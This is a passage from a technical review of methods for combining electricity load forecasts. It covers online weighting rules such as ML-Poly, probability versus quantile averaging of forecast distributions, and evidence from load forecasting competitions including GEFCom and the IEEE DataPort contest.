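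Comparing the online rules with equal weights avoids this problem, because both forecast every round. This comparison is therefore the better measure of what the updating adds.

### The learning rate that theory recommends

The learning rates that minimise the bound performed badly. For the basic rule on the Slovak data, the theoretical optimum is about 0.00000008, and the best rate in hindsight was 50 times larger. For the gradient rule, it was about 5,000 times larger. In France, the theoretically optimal rates gave an RMSE of 0.724 GW, the same as equal weights.

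The theoretical learning rate is tiny because the bound allows for a member whose forecast misses by the whole load. For two Slovak members with RMSEs of 30.4 and 32 MW, three years of daily updates at that rate would leave the worse one's weight only about 1% below the other's.

Devaine and colleagues therefore ran the rule with many learning rates in parallel and each day used the weights from whichever rate had the lowest total loss so far. If that rate was at the edge of the range, they extended the range. This online tuning has no theoretical guarantee, but it gave only slightly larger errors than the best rate in hindsight. In France, the gradient rule's RMSE was 0.640 GW with online tuning and 0.629 GW with the best rate in hindsight. The difference was somewhat larger for the fixed-share rules, which have a second setting to tune, the share $\alpha$. The gradient fixed-share rule's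 RMSE was 0.623 GW with online tuning and 0.598 GW with the best settings in hindsight.

### Large errors and missing holidays

A utility may care more about rare large errors than about the average error. Devaine and colleagues compared errors on the French data at each half-hour of the day for the gradient rule, the gradient fixed-share rule, the best member and the best fixed mixture. The gradient rule was at least as accurate as the best mixture at every half-hour. The fixed-share version was clearly better from noon to 21:00 and slightly worse from 6:00 to noon, the last hours before its next update. They suggest that an extra update around midnight would help.

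The median and the 75th and 90th percentiles of the absolute errors showed a similar pattern, and the online rules' errors were more concentrated than those of the two benchmarks. Devaine and colleagues conclude that the rules reduce the risk of large errors. The percentiles are good evidence of this for moderately bad half-hours, but weaker evidence for the worst 1%, which they don't describe.

The test also left out the days when the largest errors were most likely. It used 320 of the year's 366 days, omitting public holidays and the days before and after them, the days when the clocks change, and 21 December to 4 January. It kept August because some member models could handle the summer break. The French figures therefore describe ordinary days in a single year.

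### Rules that set their own learning rate

Rules that Gaillard and colleagues published in 2014 made tuning less of a problem. Each member gets its own learning rate, computed from how much its past losses have differed from the combination's. The bound then depends on the differences that occurred, not only on the largest one possible.

The version most used for load is ML-Poly, also written MLpol. It weights each member in proportion to the regret against that member times its learning rate, or gives it zero weight if that regret is negative. It can drop members completely and take them back later. In the two-day example, its gradient form would put all the weight on A for day 2, because only A's forecast would have moved the first day's combination towards the actual load.

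*Leveraging Graph Neural Networks to Forecast Electricity Consumption* (2024) gives the guarantee that the average error is at most roughly that of the best combination plus the square root of the number of members divided by the number of days. Adding members weakens this guarantee more than it does under the basic rule, where only the logarithm of their number matters.

ML-Poly is available in opera, a free package by Gaillard and Goude (2021) for the statistical language R. EDF's research division holds the copyright. There is also a Python version, and the package's introduction uses weekly electricity consumption as its example. The user supplies past loads and the members' forecasts, so the members can be of any kind. In *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating experts*, Gaillard and Goude examine how to build a varied set of members for French load.

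Researchers have used opera mostly when demand was changing. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) added new members on the day the lockdown began. Each got a weight of one twelfth, and the existing members shared the rest in their previous proportions. One new member, based on how demand had already changed in Italy, soon had a high weight. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) used ML-Poly for French demand during the 2022 energy crisis, partly because it needs no tuning. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) also used ML-Poly, for load after the lockdowns.

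### Tests from 2026

Wang, Goude and Yao measured how much an error shared by all members costs a rule that can only change the weights. They forecast France's average daily load from January 2019 to mid-January 2021, using the seven pre-pandemic models described earlier and leaving them unchanged. These are the RMSEs in MW:

| | Before lockdown | Lockdown | After | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
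| Best member over the whole test | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 | 1,298 |
| ML-Poly, seven members | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| ML-Poly, corrected forecasts added | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |

Reweighting the seven members lowered the error by 23% over the whole test, but the RMSE during the lockdown was still nearly 2.5 GW. The corrected forecasts, which can fall outside the members' range, come from 16 regressions of actual load on the seven members' forecasts and a constant. Wang, Goude and Yao update each regression daily, and each one discounts old data at a different speed. The best regression during the lockdown had a nominal memory of about 44 days, while the best ones before and after it had memories of 1,000 days or more. ML-Poly shifted weight to the regressions with short memories as the lockdown began, without being given its dates.

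The gain would probably be smaller for a utility that regularly refits its models, because the test did not allow refitting and revising the weights partly made up for that.

Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026), in *GraphToolbox*, tested online aggregation in a calmer year. Three of the four belong to EDF's research laboratory or work with it. They trained 46 neural networks that forecast the load of 12 French regions and differ only in how they pass information between regions. The national results for 2019 allow a comparison between reweighting fixed models and updating the models themselves:

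| | RMSE (MW) |
|---|---|
| Best of the 46 networks in hindsight | 881 |
| Equal weights, 46 networks | 832 |
| ML-Poly, 46 networks | 789 |
| XGBoost, a tree ensemble, on its own | 805 |
| One network design, mean of five training runs | 927 |
| Equal weights, those five runs | 824 |
| The same design updated daily, mean of five runs | 752 |
| Equal weights, the five updated runs | 678 |

ML-Poly's error was 5% lower than with equal weights and 10% lower than the best network's. The difference from the best network was statistically significant, but the difference from XGBoost was not, so a forecaster who had XGBoost would have gained little from training 46 networks. The 881 MW figure also came from a lucky training run; five other runs of the same design averaged 927 MW.

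Averaging those five runs gave a slightly lower error than averaging all 46 designs. Updating the network each day with recent data lowered its error by 19%, a much larger reduction than ML-Poly achieved over equal weights. All these models used recorded weather data.

When the member forecasts are very similar, daily reweighting may add little or nothing. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* ran one adaptive model of French load on three different weather forecasts and combined the three resulting 24-hour-ahead load forecasts. A different online rule, Bernstein online aggregation, gave an RMSE of 1,090 MW in 2023, against 1,097 MW for equal weights and 1,112 MW for the best member. In 2024 the figures were 958, 957 and 1,000 MW. All three members came from the same load model, which already adapted to recent demand, so changing the weights could correct little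 more. The paper settled on constant weights, fitted on 2021 and 2022, because they were simple and did about as well.

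## Combining forecasts of the whole range of possible demand

An operator needs more than a single figure for tomorrow's load to decide how much spare capacity to keep ready. If each megawatt of shortage costs nine times as much as a megawatt left idle, the cheapest capacity to hold is the 90% quantile, the level that demand has a 90% chance of staying below. Two days can have the same central forecast of 50 GW and still need different reserves, because demand is harder to predict on one of them. Forecasters therefore also produce several quantiles, or a full probability distribution, for each hour. Combining these takes more decisions than combining single figures, because a combination can get the width of the range wrong as well as its centre.

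### Calibration, sharpness and scores

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens; for example, demand stays below the 90% quantile 90% of the time. It is sharp if its ranges are narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, describe the aim as the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecast that repeats the historical distribution of load every day can be perfectly calibrated, but its ranges are too wide to be much use.

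*Forecast of Electric Power Consumed by Public Buildings* (Perna, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from three large buildings in Rome. Its ranges from the 10% to the 90% quantile should have contained 80% of outcomes, and actually contained between 78% and 89%. Their normalised average width varied much more, from 0.09 to 0.26.

Pinball loss scores one quantile at a time. For a forecast $f$ of the quantile at level $q$ and actual load $y$,

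$$L_q(f,y)=\begin{cases} q\,(y-f) & \text{if } y\ge f,\\ (1-q)\,(f-y) & \text{if } y<f.\end{cases}$$

If the forecast 90% quantile is 55 GW, the loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 when demand is 57 GW and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 when demand is 53 GW. This nine-to-one ratio matches the ratio of costs in the reserve example, and it is why the true 90% quantile has the lowest expected loss.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers the whole distribution. It is twice the average pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1:

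$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1 L_q\big(F^{-1}(q),y\big)\,dq .$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that load will be at most $x$, and $F^{-1}(q)$ is the quantile at level $q$. A lower CRPS is better, and for a single-figure forecast it equals the absolute error. If demand turns out to be 52 GW, a normal distribution centred on 50 GW with a standard deviation of 1 GW has a CRPS of 1.45 GW, while a single-figure forecast of 50 GW has a CRPS of 2 GW.

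The CRPS gives little weight to the extremes, where reserves matter most. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, letting the width of the French forecast vary with the season, weather and holidays lowered the CRPS only from 285 to 281 MW, but it cut the pinball loss by 14% at the 1% quantile and 11% at the 99% quantile.

### Two ways to average distributions

Suppose two members forecast normal distributions, one centred on 50 GW and the other on 54 GW, both with a standard deviation of 1 GW.

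Averaging probabilities means averaging, at each possible load, the members' probabilities that demand will stay below it. The result, called a linear pool, has two humps here, at 50 and 54 GW. Its mean is 52 GW. Its variance is the members' variance of 1 plus the variance of 4 between their means, so its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24 GW.

Quantile averaging means averaging the members' forecast loads at each probability level. The members' 90% quantiles are 51.28 and 55.28 GW, so the combined quantile is 53.28 GW. Doing this at every level gives a normal distribution centred on 52 GW with a standard deviation of 1 GW. Under this distribution, demand has a 68% chance of falling between 51 and 53 GW, compared with 16% under the probability average.

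These are the CRPS values, in GW, for four levels of actual demand:

| Actual load (GW) | Mean of the members' scores | Probability average | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 53 | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 54 | 1.83 | 1.12 | 1.45 |
| 56 | 3.44 | 2.73 | 3.44 |

The quantile average does better when demand falls between the centres of the members' forecasts, and worse when demand falls near or beyond one of them. At a demand of 56 GW, it scores almost no better than the members do on average, for the same reason that averaging doesn't lower absolute error when all members forecast too low.

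The probability average beats the members' mean score by 0.72 GW in every row, apart from rounding. Krüger (2026) proves in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* that, for the CRPS and a large family of related scores, the probability average's score equals the members' mean score minus their disagreement. This disagreement can be computed before the outcome is known. The spread identity for squared error is a special case of this result.

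This guarantee does not extend to pinball loss at a single level. The 90% quantile of the probability average is 54.84 GW, well above the average of the members' 90% quantiles. If demand turned out to be 50 GW, the probability average's loss at this level would be 0.48, compared with an average of 0.33 for the members. Averaging quantiles never gives a higher loss than the members' average loss at any level, so it is the safer choice for an operator who needs only one quantile.

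### Why averaging calibrated members makes the range too wide

Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that averaging the probabilities from calibrated but differing forecasts of a yes-or-no event gives an uncalibrated forecast. Their 2011 paper extends this result to whole distributions and shows that the combined range is too wide.

If a pool averages the probabilities from calibrated members, demand lands near the centre of the combined forecast more often than the forecast implies. After each outcome, we can record the probability that a member had given to demand being no higher than it was. For a calibrated member, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The pool's value is the average of its members' values. Averaging values that aren't perfectly correlated lowers their variance, so the pool's values cluster more closely around 0.5.

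When members disagree, the spread of their centres adds to the pool's variance. Averaging the centres also reduces the mean squared error below the members' average, by the average spread. If the members' stated variances are right, the pool's variance is therefore too large by twice the average spread. Krüger proves the corresponding result for the CRPS.

Quantile averaging doesn't restore calibration either. If the members are normal with equal standard deviations, the combined forecast is as wide as each member, although its centre is more accurate. Its variance is therefore too large by the spread between the members' centres, while probability averaging makes it too large by twice that spread. In an example from Krüger, the outcome is the sum of three independent components and some noise, and each of three forecasters knows one component. The members' variances are correct and average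 3.5. Probability averaging raises the variance to about 4.17 and quantile averaging leaves it at 3.5, but the mean squared error of the averaged centre is only 2.83.

### Which average to use

Many real member forecasts are overconfident, with ranges that are too narrow. Probability averaging can correct this, which Gneiting and Ranjan offer as one explanation for its success in practice. Whether the correction is large enough depends on how much the members disagree. The table assumes two unbiased, normally distributed forecasts whose centres have errors with a standard deviation of 2 GW. The last column gives the standard deviation that the combined forecast should have. All figures are in GW except the correlation.

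| Members' stated standard deviation | Error correlation | Quantile average | Probability average | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (correct) | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| 1.5 (too narrow) | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| 1.5 (too narrow) | 0.9 | 1.50 | 1.57 | 1.95 |

When the individual forecasts are calibrated, quantile averaging comes closer to the right width than probability averaging, but its range from the 10% to the 90% quantile would still contain demand 86% of the time instead of 80%. When the forecasts are overconfident and disagree, probability averaging is almost right. When they are overconfident and similar, both averages are too narrow because the forecasts disagree too little to widen the combined range enough. Load models that share a weather forecast could easily have this problem.

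A forecaster choosing between the two methods can therefore start by checking how often demand fell within each member's past forecast ranges. Quantile averaging suits members whose ranges have been about right or too wide, while probability averaging suits members that have been overconfident in different ways. Probability averaging also works better when members describe distinct possibilities, such as a factory running or shutting down, because quantile averaging would put the most probability on demand halfway between the two, which may be the least likely outcome.

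If every member's range is too wide, no set of positive weights can narrow the probability average to the right width. Gneiting and Ranjan propose adjusting the combined probabilities with a beta transformation, a curve fitted to past outcomes that can narrow or widen the distribution.

The choice of average may matter less than the quality of the forecasts being combined. Krüger simulated three calibrated forecasters and measured the CRPS of equal-weight combinations. When all three were equally good, probability averaging scored 0.96 and quantile averaging 0.95, both better than the best single forecaster's 1.05. When one was about 30% better than the others, the two averages scored 1.09 and 1.08, both worse than that forecaster's 1.01. A forecaster with all three forecasters' information would have scored 0.68 in both cases.

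### Using disagreement to set the width

A probability average becomes wider whenever its member forecasts disagree. In Krüger's study of US inflation forecasts, disagreement between a survey and a statistical model made up 7% of the pool's expected score on average, but 47% in the last quarter of 2008 and 52% in the second quarter of 2020. In both crises, relying on the survey would have been better than widening the range, because the survey used more recent information and correctly forecast lower inflation. The survey alone also did better on current-quarter forecasts over the whole test, scoring 1.10 against 1.19 for the equal-weight pool.

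Disagreement between forecasts can instead be an input to a model of the forecast distribution's width, with its effect estimated from past data. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* did this for French load. It averaged the centres of the three load forecasts described earlier, one for each weather forecast, and fitted a normal distribution around the average. The standard deviation of this distribution depended on the season, the weather and other variables, which in one version included the standard deviation of the three load forecasts. The table shows the change in pinball loss for forecasts 24 hours ahead, relative to the basic load model with Météo-France's weather forecast alone.

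| Forecast | 1% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather forecasts combined, basic width | −13% | −9% |
| Combined, with a fitted width | −18% | −11% |
| Combined, with disagreement added to the fitted width | −21% | −17% |

Adding the members' disagreement about the central forecast helped most at the 99% quantile, the one that matters for avoiding a shortage. Adding their disagreement about the width did not further improve forecasts of the extremes. The researchers suggest that differences between the central forecasts reflect diverging weather forecasts and change a lot over time, while differences in the stated widths are fairly constant.

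### Quantile regression averaging

Many load models produce only a single figure. Quantile regression averaging, which Nowotarski and Weron proposed, turns several such forecasts into quantiles. For each level $q$, it fits

$$\hat y_q=\beta_{0,q}+\beta_{1,q}f_1+\dots+\beta_{M,q}f_M$$

by choosing the coefficients that minimise total pinball loss on past data. For two similar members, the 90% quantile might come out as half of each forecast plus 1,100 MW, and the 10% quantile as half of each minus 1,000 MW. The members need no ranges of their own, because the regression learns the width from their past errors. Since it fits each level separately, the 80% quantile can occasionally come out above the 90% one. The simplest remedy is to sort the quantiles afterwards.

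The width can depend on the members' forecasts, but only linearly. If it grows when the first member's forecast is higher than the second's, for example, it will shrink when the first is lower. To widen the range for disagreement in either direction, the forecaster has to add the size of the disagreement as a separate input, as the French researchers did in their model of the width.

Liu and colleagues tested quantile regression averaging on sister forecasts, the closely related regressions described earlier, with data from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014. They scored the results with pinball loss and the Winkler score, which is the width of a range plus a penalty when demand falls outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance between demand and the nearest end of the range. Quantile regression averaging was "dominantly better" than several benchmark methods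 on both scores, and Hong reports that it also beat the probabilistic forecasts from individual models.

Beating individual models doesn't show how much of the gain comes from a more accurate centre and how much from a better estimate of the width. Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron (2026), in *From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions*, provide a useful comparison, because they applied quantile regression to one forecast at a time. They forecast day-ahead load in Germany, Poland and New England from the end of 2020 to the end of 2025, using archived temperature forecasts. One set of inputs was the grid operators' own forecasts. The other was a corrected forecast from a regression on those forecasts, past load, temperature and the day of the week. These are the pinball losses in MW, averaged over 99 quantiles:

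| Central forecast and method for the range | Germany | Poland | New England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's, quantile regression | 721.7 | 147.9 | 86.2 |
| Corrected, quantile regression | 505.4 | 124.6 | 55.3 |
| Corrected, quantiles of past errors added | 505.5 | 124.5 | 55.7 |
| Corrected, normal distribution with modelled centre and width | 484.6 | 119.1 | 53.7 |

Correcting the central forecast lowered the loss by 16% to 36%. Once it was corrected, quantile regression was hardly better than the simplest method, which adds the quantiles of past errors to the central forecast. Modelling the distribution with more input variables lowered the loss by a further 3% to 4%. These results suggest that much of the benefit of quantile regression averaging could come from combining the central forecasts, but confirming this would require a test with several member forecasts.

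### Weights that differ between quantiles

Some members may be better at forecasting ordinary demand and others at forecasting extremes. *Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts* therefore gives each member a separate weight at each quantile. The members already produce quantile forecasts, and the method chooses the weights that minimise pinball loss on past data. The weights at each quantile must be non-negative and sum to one.

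The main test used hourly load from 2013 to 2016 for New England and its eight zones. The 13 models combined were five neural networks, four random forests and four sets of boosted trees. The researchers trained and tuned them on the first two years, estimated the weights on the third year and tested day-ahead forecasts on the fourth. The table gives the pinball loss for New England as a whole, averaged over the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, and the mean change across all nine loads.

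| Method | New England | Mean change against the best member |
|---|---|---|
| Best member | 288.6 | – |
| Equal weights | 280.4 | −2.3% |
| Weights inversely proportional to past loss | 280.3 | −2.3% |
| Quantile regression without constraints | 277.5 | −3.2% |
| Constrained weights | 270.0 | −4.1% |

The paper gives the average improvement from constrained weights as 4.39%, slightly more than its printed scores imply. It also says that the method had the lowest loss for all nine loads, but the scores show a variant slightly ahead in two zones. Either way, averaging the quantiles with equal weights already achieved more than half of the improvement. (For single households, constrained weights gained even less over equal weights.)

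The estimated weights changed erratically from one quantile to the next. One random forest received 39% of the weight at the 60% quantile, nothing at the 70% quantile and 21% at the 80% quantile. Its skill is unlikely to have varied that much. The members within each family differed in only one setting, so shifting weight between them probably changed the loss very little. The paper did not test constrained weights that were the same at every quantile, so its results can't show whether letting the weights vary helped.

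The weights follow a more regular pattern for electricity prices. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) combined a neural network and a random forest for the British day-ahead market and re-estimated the weights every week. The forest typically had more weight from the 5% to the 20% quantile and at the 90% and 95% quantiles, and the network had more from the 30% to the 80% quantile. Each model had more weight where it was stronger on its own. Load may not follow the same pattern, since prices have much more extreme spikes.

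Equal weights are often hard to beat because estimated weights contain error, and estimating separate weights for many quantiles adds to that error. Berrisch and Ziel's method in *CRPS Learning* (2021) updates the weights at each quantile after every observation, using the same kind of online rule that EDF's researchers use for single-figure forecasts. It can also smooth the weights across neighbouring quantiles, which makes them less noisy, as *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* (2023) explains.

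Fixed weights are risky when demand patterns change, for forecasts of ranges as well as single figures. *An online probabilistic combination framework for power load forecasting under concept-drifting scenarios* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on load data from three cities. Ordinary combinations became 12% less accurate when the patterns shifted, and some did worse than the individual models they combined. An online method that chose its weights to minimise the CRPS was 14% more accurate than the best individual model.

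## Forecasting competitions before and after the COVID-19 lockdowns

The organisers of a forecasting competition hide the outcomes until the teams have submitted their forecasts. This makes it much harder to tune a combination to the test than in a back-test, where the researcher can look up the demand being forecast. Every team also uses the same data and is scored by the same rule. This is valuable because the nearly 3,000 papers on short-term load forecasting use such different data, error measures and benchmarks that it is difficult to tell which methods are best, as Donaldson, Browell and Gilbert (2023) observe in *Predicting the magnitude and timing of peak electricity demand*.

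A competition's ranking is weak evidence about whether combining models helps, because losing teams combine models too. If 80 of 100 teams average several models and averaging makes no difference, about eight of the top ten entries will still be averages. Entries also differ in other ways, such as their temperature data and treatment of holidays. Teams that report their own scores with and without the combination provide more useful evidence, though they usually calculate these scores after the contest, when the outcomes are known.

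### A single regression wins in 2012

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition (GEFCom) ran in 2012, 2014 and 2017. *Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012*, by Hong, Pinson and Fan (2013), reports that the first had a load track and a wind power track and attracted hundreds of participants. *A gradient boosting approach to the Kaggle load forecasting competition*, by Ben Taieb and Hyndman, describes the load task. The 105 teams received four and a half years of hourly load for 20 zones of a US utility, with temperatures from 11 weather stations, but did not know where the zones or stations were. Eight weeks of load were missing, and the teams had to fill them in using the recorded temperatures and the load on both sides of each gap. They also had to forecast load for the week after the record ended, for which they had no temperatures.

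In *A refined parametric model for short term load forecasting*, the winners, Charlton and Singleton (2014), used a regression on temperature, its square and a trend, fitted separately for each zone, hour, season and type of day. They refined the model step by step and published its weighted RMSE on the hidden data after each step.

| Step | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' benchmark | 95,588 | – |
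| First version of the regression | 84,362 | – |
| Models for several weather stations combined | 83,461 | −901 |
| Terms for the day within the season | 79,102 | −4,359 |
| Four seasons instead of two | 76,736 | −2,366 |
| Correction for errors in neighbouring weeks | 73,646 | −3,090 |
| Implausibly low loads removed | 73,526 | −120 |
| Main public holidays treated as weekends | 70,628 | −2,898 |
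| Smoother temperature forecast | 67,087 | −3,541 |

Only the step in the third row combines models. For each group of hours, Charlton and Singleton fitted one model per weather station and combined the five that fitted best, using least-squares weights that could not be negative. This reduced the error by 1.1%, about a twentieth of the total improvement. The reduction might have been larger or smaller at a different point in the sequence, but four of the other steps each reduced the error by more than three times as much.

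Their actual entry scored 67,214, slightly worse than the last row. It included two more changes that improved the provisional scores published during the contest but worsened the final score. A provisional leaderboard lets teams tune to part of the test, so competitions don't remove that problem completely.

*GEFCom2012 winners* (Hong, 2013) lists James Lloyd of the University of Cambridge second. In *GEFCom2012 hierarchical load forecasting* (2014), Lloyd used two general-purpose machine-learning methods, gradient boosting and Gaussian processes, with few adjustments for electricity. Gradient boosting adds up many small models, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones.

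A team from EDF and the French research institute INRIA came third with a hybrid. The model, described in *GEFCom2012* (Nedellec, Cugliari and Goude, 2014), added a long-term trend, an additive model of temperature and the calendar, and a random forest that predicted the additive model's errors. For the whole system, the forest lowered the RMSE by 8%, from 58,164 to 53,537 kW. In single zones, it lowered the error by an average of about 5% when filling gaps and 4% when forecasting.

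The forest raised the error for zone 9 by 17% in gaps and 7% in forecasts. According to Charlton and Singleton, that zone's load is industrial and depends mainly on factory schedules. The forest was trained on only four weeks of errors near the target week, and it may have fitted irregular factory activity as if it were a pattern. In other zones the short training period probably helped, because it let the forest correct for recent changes that the additive model had missed. When filling gaps, the forest also had two weeks of errors from after the gap, which are never available in real forecasting.

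Ben Taieb and Hyndman filled each gap in the data by combining two sets of estimates, one working forwards from the data before the gap and the other working backwards from the data after it, with weights that depended on the hour of the week. For the final week, they averaged forecasts based on the three most useful weather stations. Hong lists them fourth among the winners, although they give their own rank as fifth.

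### Forecasting quantiles in 2014 and 2017

*Probabilistic energy forecasting* describes the 2014 competition, which had four tracks for probabilistic forecasts: load, price, wind and solar. In the load track, teams had to supply 99 quantiles for every hour of the following month. They did this weekly for 15 rounds, of which the last 12 counted.

Gaillard and colleagues won the load track with a hybrid of an additive model and quantile regression, according to *Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts*. Jingrui Xie came third, as Hong (2015) reports in *Winners Announced for Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014*. Xie combined forecasts from several statistical and artificial-intelligence techniques, and *GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016) describes the combining step as largely similar to one in commercial software from 2012. In *GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric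 load forecasting using time series and semi-parametric regression models*, an EDF team instead ran one regression on simulated temperatures and added resampled past errors to get a range of forecasts.

The clearest figures on combining come from another winning entry, Stephen Haben and Georgios Giasemidis's *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression*. For the first day of the month, they used a single method based on the distribution of past load at similar temperatures. For the rest of the month, they took a weighted average of two sets of quantiles, one from quantile regression and the other from the distribution of past load at similar hours of the week. They used earlier rounds to estimate the weights, which changed from week to week.

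The competition score was the average percentage improvement on a benchmark that repeated the previous year's load, with later rounds counting more. The combination would have scored 51.4%, against 48.7% for each of the two best single methods and 50.8% for the team that won. Its pinball loss would have been about 5% lower than that of the best single methods. But Haben and Giasemidis devised the combination only after the eleventh round, so its scores for earlier rounds benefit from hindsight. They had submitted other forecasts in those rounds, and their actual score was 48.5%.

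The last four rounds are a fairer test, because Haben and Giasemidis set the weights beforehand. In the first three, the combination had an average pinball loss of 5.36, 1% lower than the next best method's 5.41. In the last round, for December 2011, its loss was 9.55, compared with 7.84 for the simplest of their methods. Over all four rounds, the combination averaged 6.41. The temperature method alone averaged 6.09, but nobody would have chosen it in advance, because it had been the worst of their methods for whole months up to then. Haben and Giasemidis suggest that temperatures were unusually stable that autumn.

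The 2017 competition attracted more than 300 people from over 30 countries and was the first in the series in which teams forecast in real time, according to Hong, Xie and Black (2019), in *Global energy forecasting competition 2017*. About 100 teams entered its qualifying match. They forecast nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, of hourly load for eight New England zones, for Massachusetts and for the whole region. The forecasts covered a full month, and the latest load data were more than a month old when that month began. One track limited the data teams could use, and the other allowed any data they could find.

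*Machine learning methods for GEFCom2017 probabilistic load forecasting* (Smyl and Hua, 2019) describes an entry that came third in the qualifying match. It used a plain average of the quantiles from gradient boosting, a random forest that produces quantiles, and neural networks. Equal weights were good enough for a leading place against about 100 teams, but it is unclear how much the averaging contributed, since one of the models might have placed just as high alone.

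The single model in *Quantile Regression for Qualifying Match of GEFCom2017 Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (Ziel, 2018) did about as well, coming second in the open-data track and fourth in the other. Ziel fitted a separate regression for each hour and quantile, with 46 coefficients for the day of the week, the time of year and changes in the weekly pattern over the year. Ziel ignored public holidays and used temperature only to estimate the long-term trend.

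Leaving out temperature would make a day-ahead forecast much less accurate. One to two months ahead, though, a temperature forecast adds little to the normal weather for the season, which the calendar terms already represent. Combining forecasts may also help less at these horizons, because models that all depend mainly on the calendar will tend to make the same errors.

### Daily energy use and daily peaks

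In the npower Forecasting Challenge of 2015, students and professionals predicted the daily energy use of a group of customers. In *Combining Load Forecasts from Independent Experts*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2015) describe a refined version of a top-three entry. They made forecasts with regression, ARIMA, neural networks and random forests, then averaged the ones that did best in a validation period. The combined forecasts were, on average, more accurate than those from a single technique.

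The BigDEAL Challenge of 2022, organised by academics at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, was about daily peaks. In the final, teams forecast the size and hour of each day's peak, and the shape of load around it, for three local US distribution companies. The organisers released the data for 2018 in six rounds and supplied day-ahead temperature forecasts instead of recorded temperatures. Donaldson and colleagues came fourth overall and third for the size of the peak. Their basic forecast was the average of a regression and gradient-boosted trees. These are its errors for the size of the peak, as MAPE in percent, which they computed after the contest:

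| Round | Regression | Boosted trees | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 5.41 | 6.18 | 5.23 |
| March–May | 5.31 | 4.96 | 5.01 |
| June–July | 4.91 | 5.00 | 4.74 |
| August | 3.69 | 3.34 | 3.48 |
| September–October | 8.20 | 7.68 | 7.65 |
| November–December | 4.34 | 4.40 | 4.20 |
| Mean | 5.31 | 5.26 | 5.05 |

The average beat both members in four of the six rounds, and its mean error was 4% below that of the better member. The better member kept changing, which made it hard to pick in advance. A forecaster who always used whichever member had been more accurate in the previous round would have had a mean error of 5.22% from the second round on, against 5.02% for the average.

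Donaldson and colleagues also tried averaging forecasts made with the temperature series shifted an hour earlier, unshifted and shifted an hour later. This tripled the computing time and lowered the mean error only from 5.05% to 5.04%, presumably because the three versions of each model made such similar errors that few cancelled out. Averaging could also do little to reduce the errors caused by the hurricane that cut power supplies in September, because the training data contained nothing like it.

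Changing the method between rounds made the team's forecasts somewhat less accurate. In the second round they dropped the temperature shifts, which made their score for the timing of the peak 7% worse. In the fifth round they gave more weight to hours near the peak when fitting the regression. This worked badly, so they stopped using it for the size of the peak, but in the sixth round it would have lowered the error from 4.19% to 4.00%.

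Rubattu, Maroni and Corani (2023) also placed high in this challenge. They used gradient boosting and improved accuracy further by combining forecasts made at different time scales.

### A competition for the period after the lockdowns

The lockdowns of spring 2020 changed demand so abruptly that models fitted to earlier years performed badly, and demand had still not returned to its old pattern a year later. IEEE DataPort, a data platform of the engineering association IEEE, hosted a competition on forecasting load in these conditions. The data came from an undisclosed place with an average load of 1.1 GW, enough for about a million people. Each day the teams received load data up to 8:00 and forecast every hour of the next day, 16 to 40 hours ahead. The organisers scored the forecasts by MAE over the 30 days from 18 January to 16 February 2021.

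Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude of EDF describe their winning entry in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*. They started with ordinary models, fitted separately for each hour of the day on data up to the end of 2019. These included an autoregression, a linear regression, an additive model and a small neural network. The linear regression used weather, the calendar, the load a week earlier and the latest available load for the same hour.

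They also improved the organisers' temperature forecasts, which had a mean absolute error of 3.0°C in 2020. Errors from previous days helped predict the next ones, and a regression on these past errors lowered the mean absolute error to 1.7°C.

### Two ways of correcting a model's errors

De Vilmarest and Goude tested two corrections to the additive model on data from January and February 2020, before the lockdowns. One was a random forest trained to predict the model's errors, as in EDF's 2012 entry. The other, an "intraday correction", was an autoregression on the model's errors in the latest 24 available hours. If the model's forecasts had been 20 MW too low throughout the previous evening and night, this correction would raise the next day's forecast.

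| Additive model | MAE, January–February 2020 (MW) |
|---|---|
| On its own | 20.7 |
| With the random forest | 23.0 |
| With the intraday correction | 19.3 |
| With both | 23.7 |

The forest raised the error by 11%, although a similar forest had helped in 2012. The 2012 forest was trained on the four weeks around the target, while this one was trained on nearly three years of the additive model's errors on its own training data. A forest can easily fit chance patterns in such data that don't recur. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but the two tests also differed in location and inputs.

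The intraday correction lowered the error of all four main models by 3% to 8% in those two months. It helped much more in the competition period, when the old models were badly out of date, cutting the neural network's error by 57%.

### Letting the coefficients drift

The main part of the winning method lets a model's coefficients change every day. Take the simplest case, in which a model forecasts $x_t$ and a single coefficient $\theta_t$ scales that forecast up or down. Actual load is then

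$$y_t=\theta_t x_t+\text{noise},\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\text{a random step}.$$

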